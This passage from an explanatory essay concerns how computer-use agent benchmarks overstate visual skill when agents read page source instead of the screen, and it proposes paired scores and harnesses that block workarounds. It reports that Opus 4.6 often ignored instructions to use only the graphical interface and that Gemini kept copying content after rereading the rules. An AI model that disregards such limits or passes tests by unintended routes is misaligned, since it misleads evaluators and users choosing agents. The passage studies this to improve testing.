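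Agents can also miss a video, a spoken instruction or a message that soon disappears, because they currently take only one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds and receive no sound (Li and Shi, 2026, *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*). When Li and Shi gave models extra frames, speech transcripts and running notes on what had changed, success on 100 browser tasks of this kind rose by up to 48 percentage points. A benchmark wouldn't reveal this weakness if the agent could find the same information in the page's code.

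Suppose two agents read product pages correctly from screenshots 60% and 90% of the time, and both read source code correctly 99% of the time. If the source contains the answer in nine tasks out of ten and they always use it when they can, their scores would be:

```text
weaker agent:    0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%
stronger agent:  0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 90% = 98.1%
```

In this hypothetical example, a 30-point difference in visual skill becomes a 3-point difference in benchmark score. The score would badly mislead someone choosing between these agents for work with scanned documents.

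In *RecreationWorld*, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max both rebuilt an Android messaging app, but only Qwen received images in this test. Both scored roughly 41% on the programmed tests, within about a point of each other. On the visual tests, Qwen scored 61.3% and GLM 45.2%. GLM's version left out a warning icon and a large illustration, which it could not see.

The simplest way to serve both users and developers is to report two scores. The first, from a test where the agent may use any permitted route, measures how often users get what they want. The second, from a test where workarounds are unavailable, measures how well the agent uses the interface. The difference between the two scores shows how much the agent depends on workarounds, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0.

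For the second test, removing the other routes is safer than forbidding them. Opus 4.6 often ignored instructions to use only the graphical interface, and Gemini went on copying Kartova's content after rereading the rules. A test could disable view-source and the developer tools, and give the agent no terminal.

Developers can also write tasks that seem to require looking or listening, as Li and Shi did. In one of their tasks, five customer reviews rotate on the screen, and the agent has to count how many contain the word "excellent". But all five reviews may well be in the page's code, where an agent with view-source could search for the word without watching the reviews rotate. A task like this tests perception only if the harness also blocks text access to the page.

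If a test leaves every route open, researchers can still use the agent's log to classify the routes it took, but counting clicks isn't enough. When Claude Opus 5 rebuilt a text editor in RecreationWorld, it used the desktop-control tool 19 times and the command line 221 times. Of those 221 commands, 88 operated, moved or took screenshots of windows, so counting only desktop-control calls would have greatly understated its use of the interface.

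Mohanbabu and colleagues' four levels are better suited to this, because their program labels each action by what it did and which method it belonged to. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 77% to 87% of actions, depending on the kind of label. That is probably accurate enough to estimate how often agents use a workaround, but not to decide whether a particular run should pass.

Jang and colleagues could largely settle the question for GPT-5.4 by rerunning the 23 tasks several times with view-source disabled and several times with it available. If the agent did about equally well without view-source, perhaps by reloading pages or choosing other shops, then reading page source would have contributed little to its Odysseys score.
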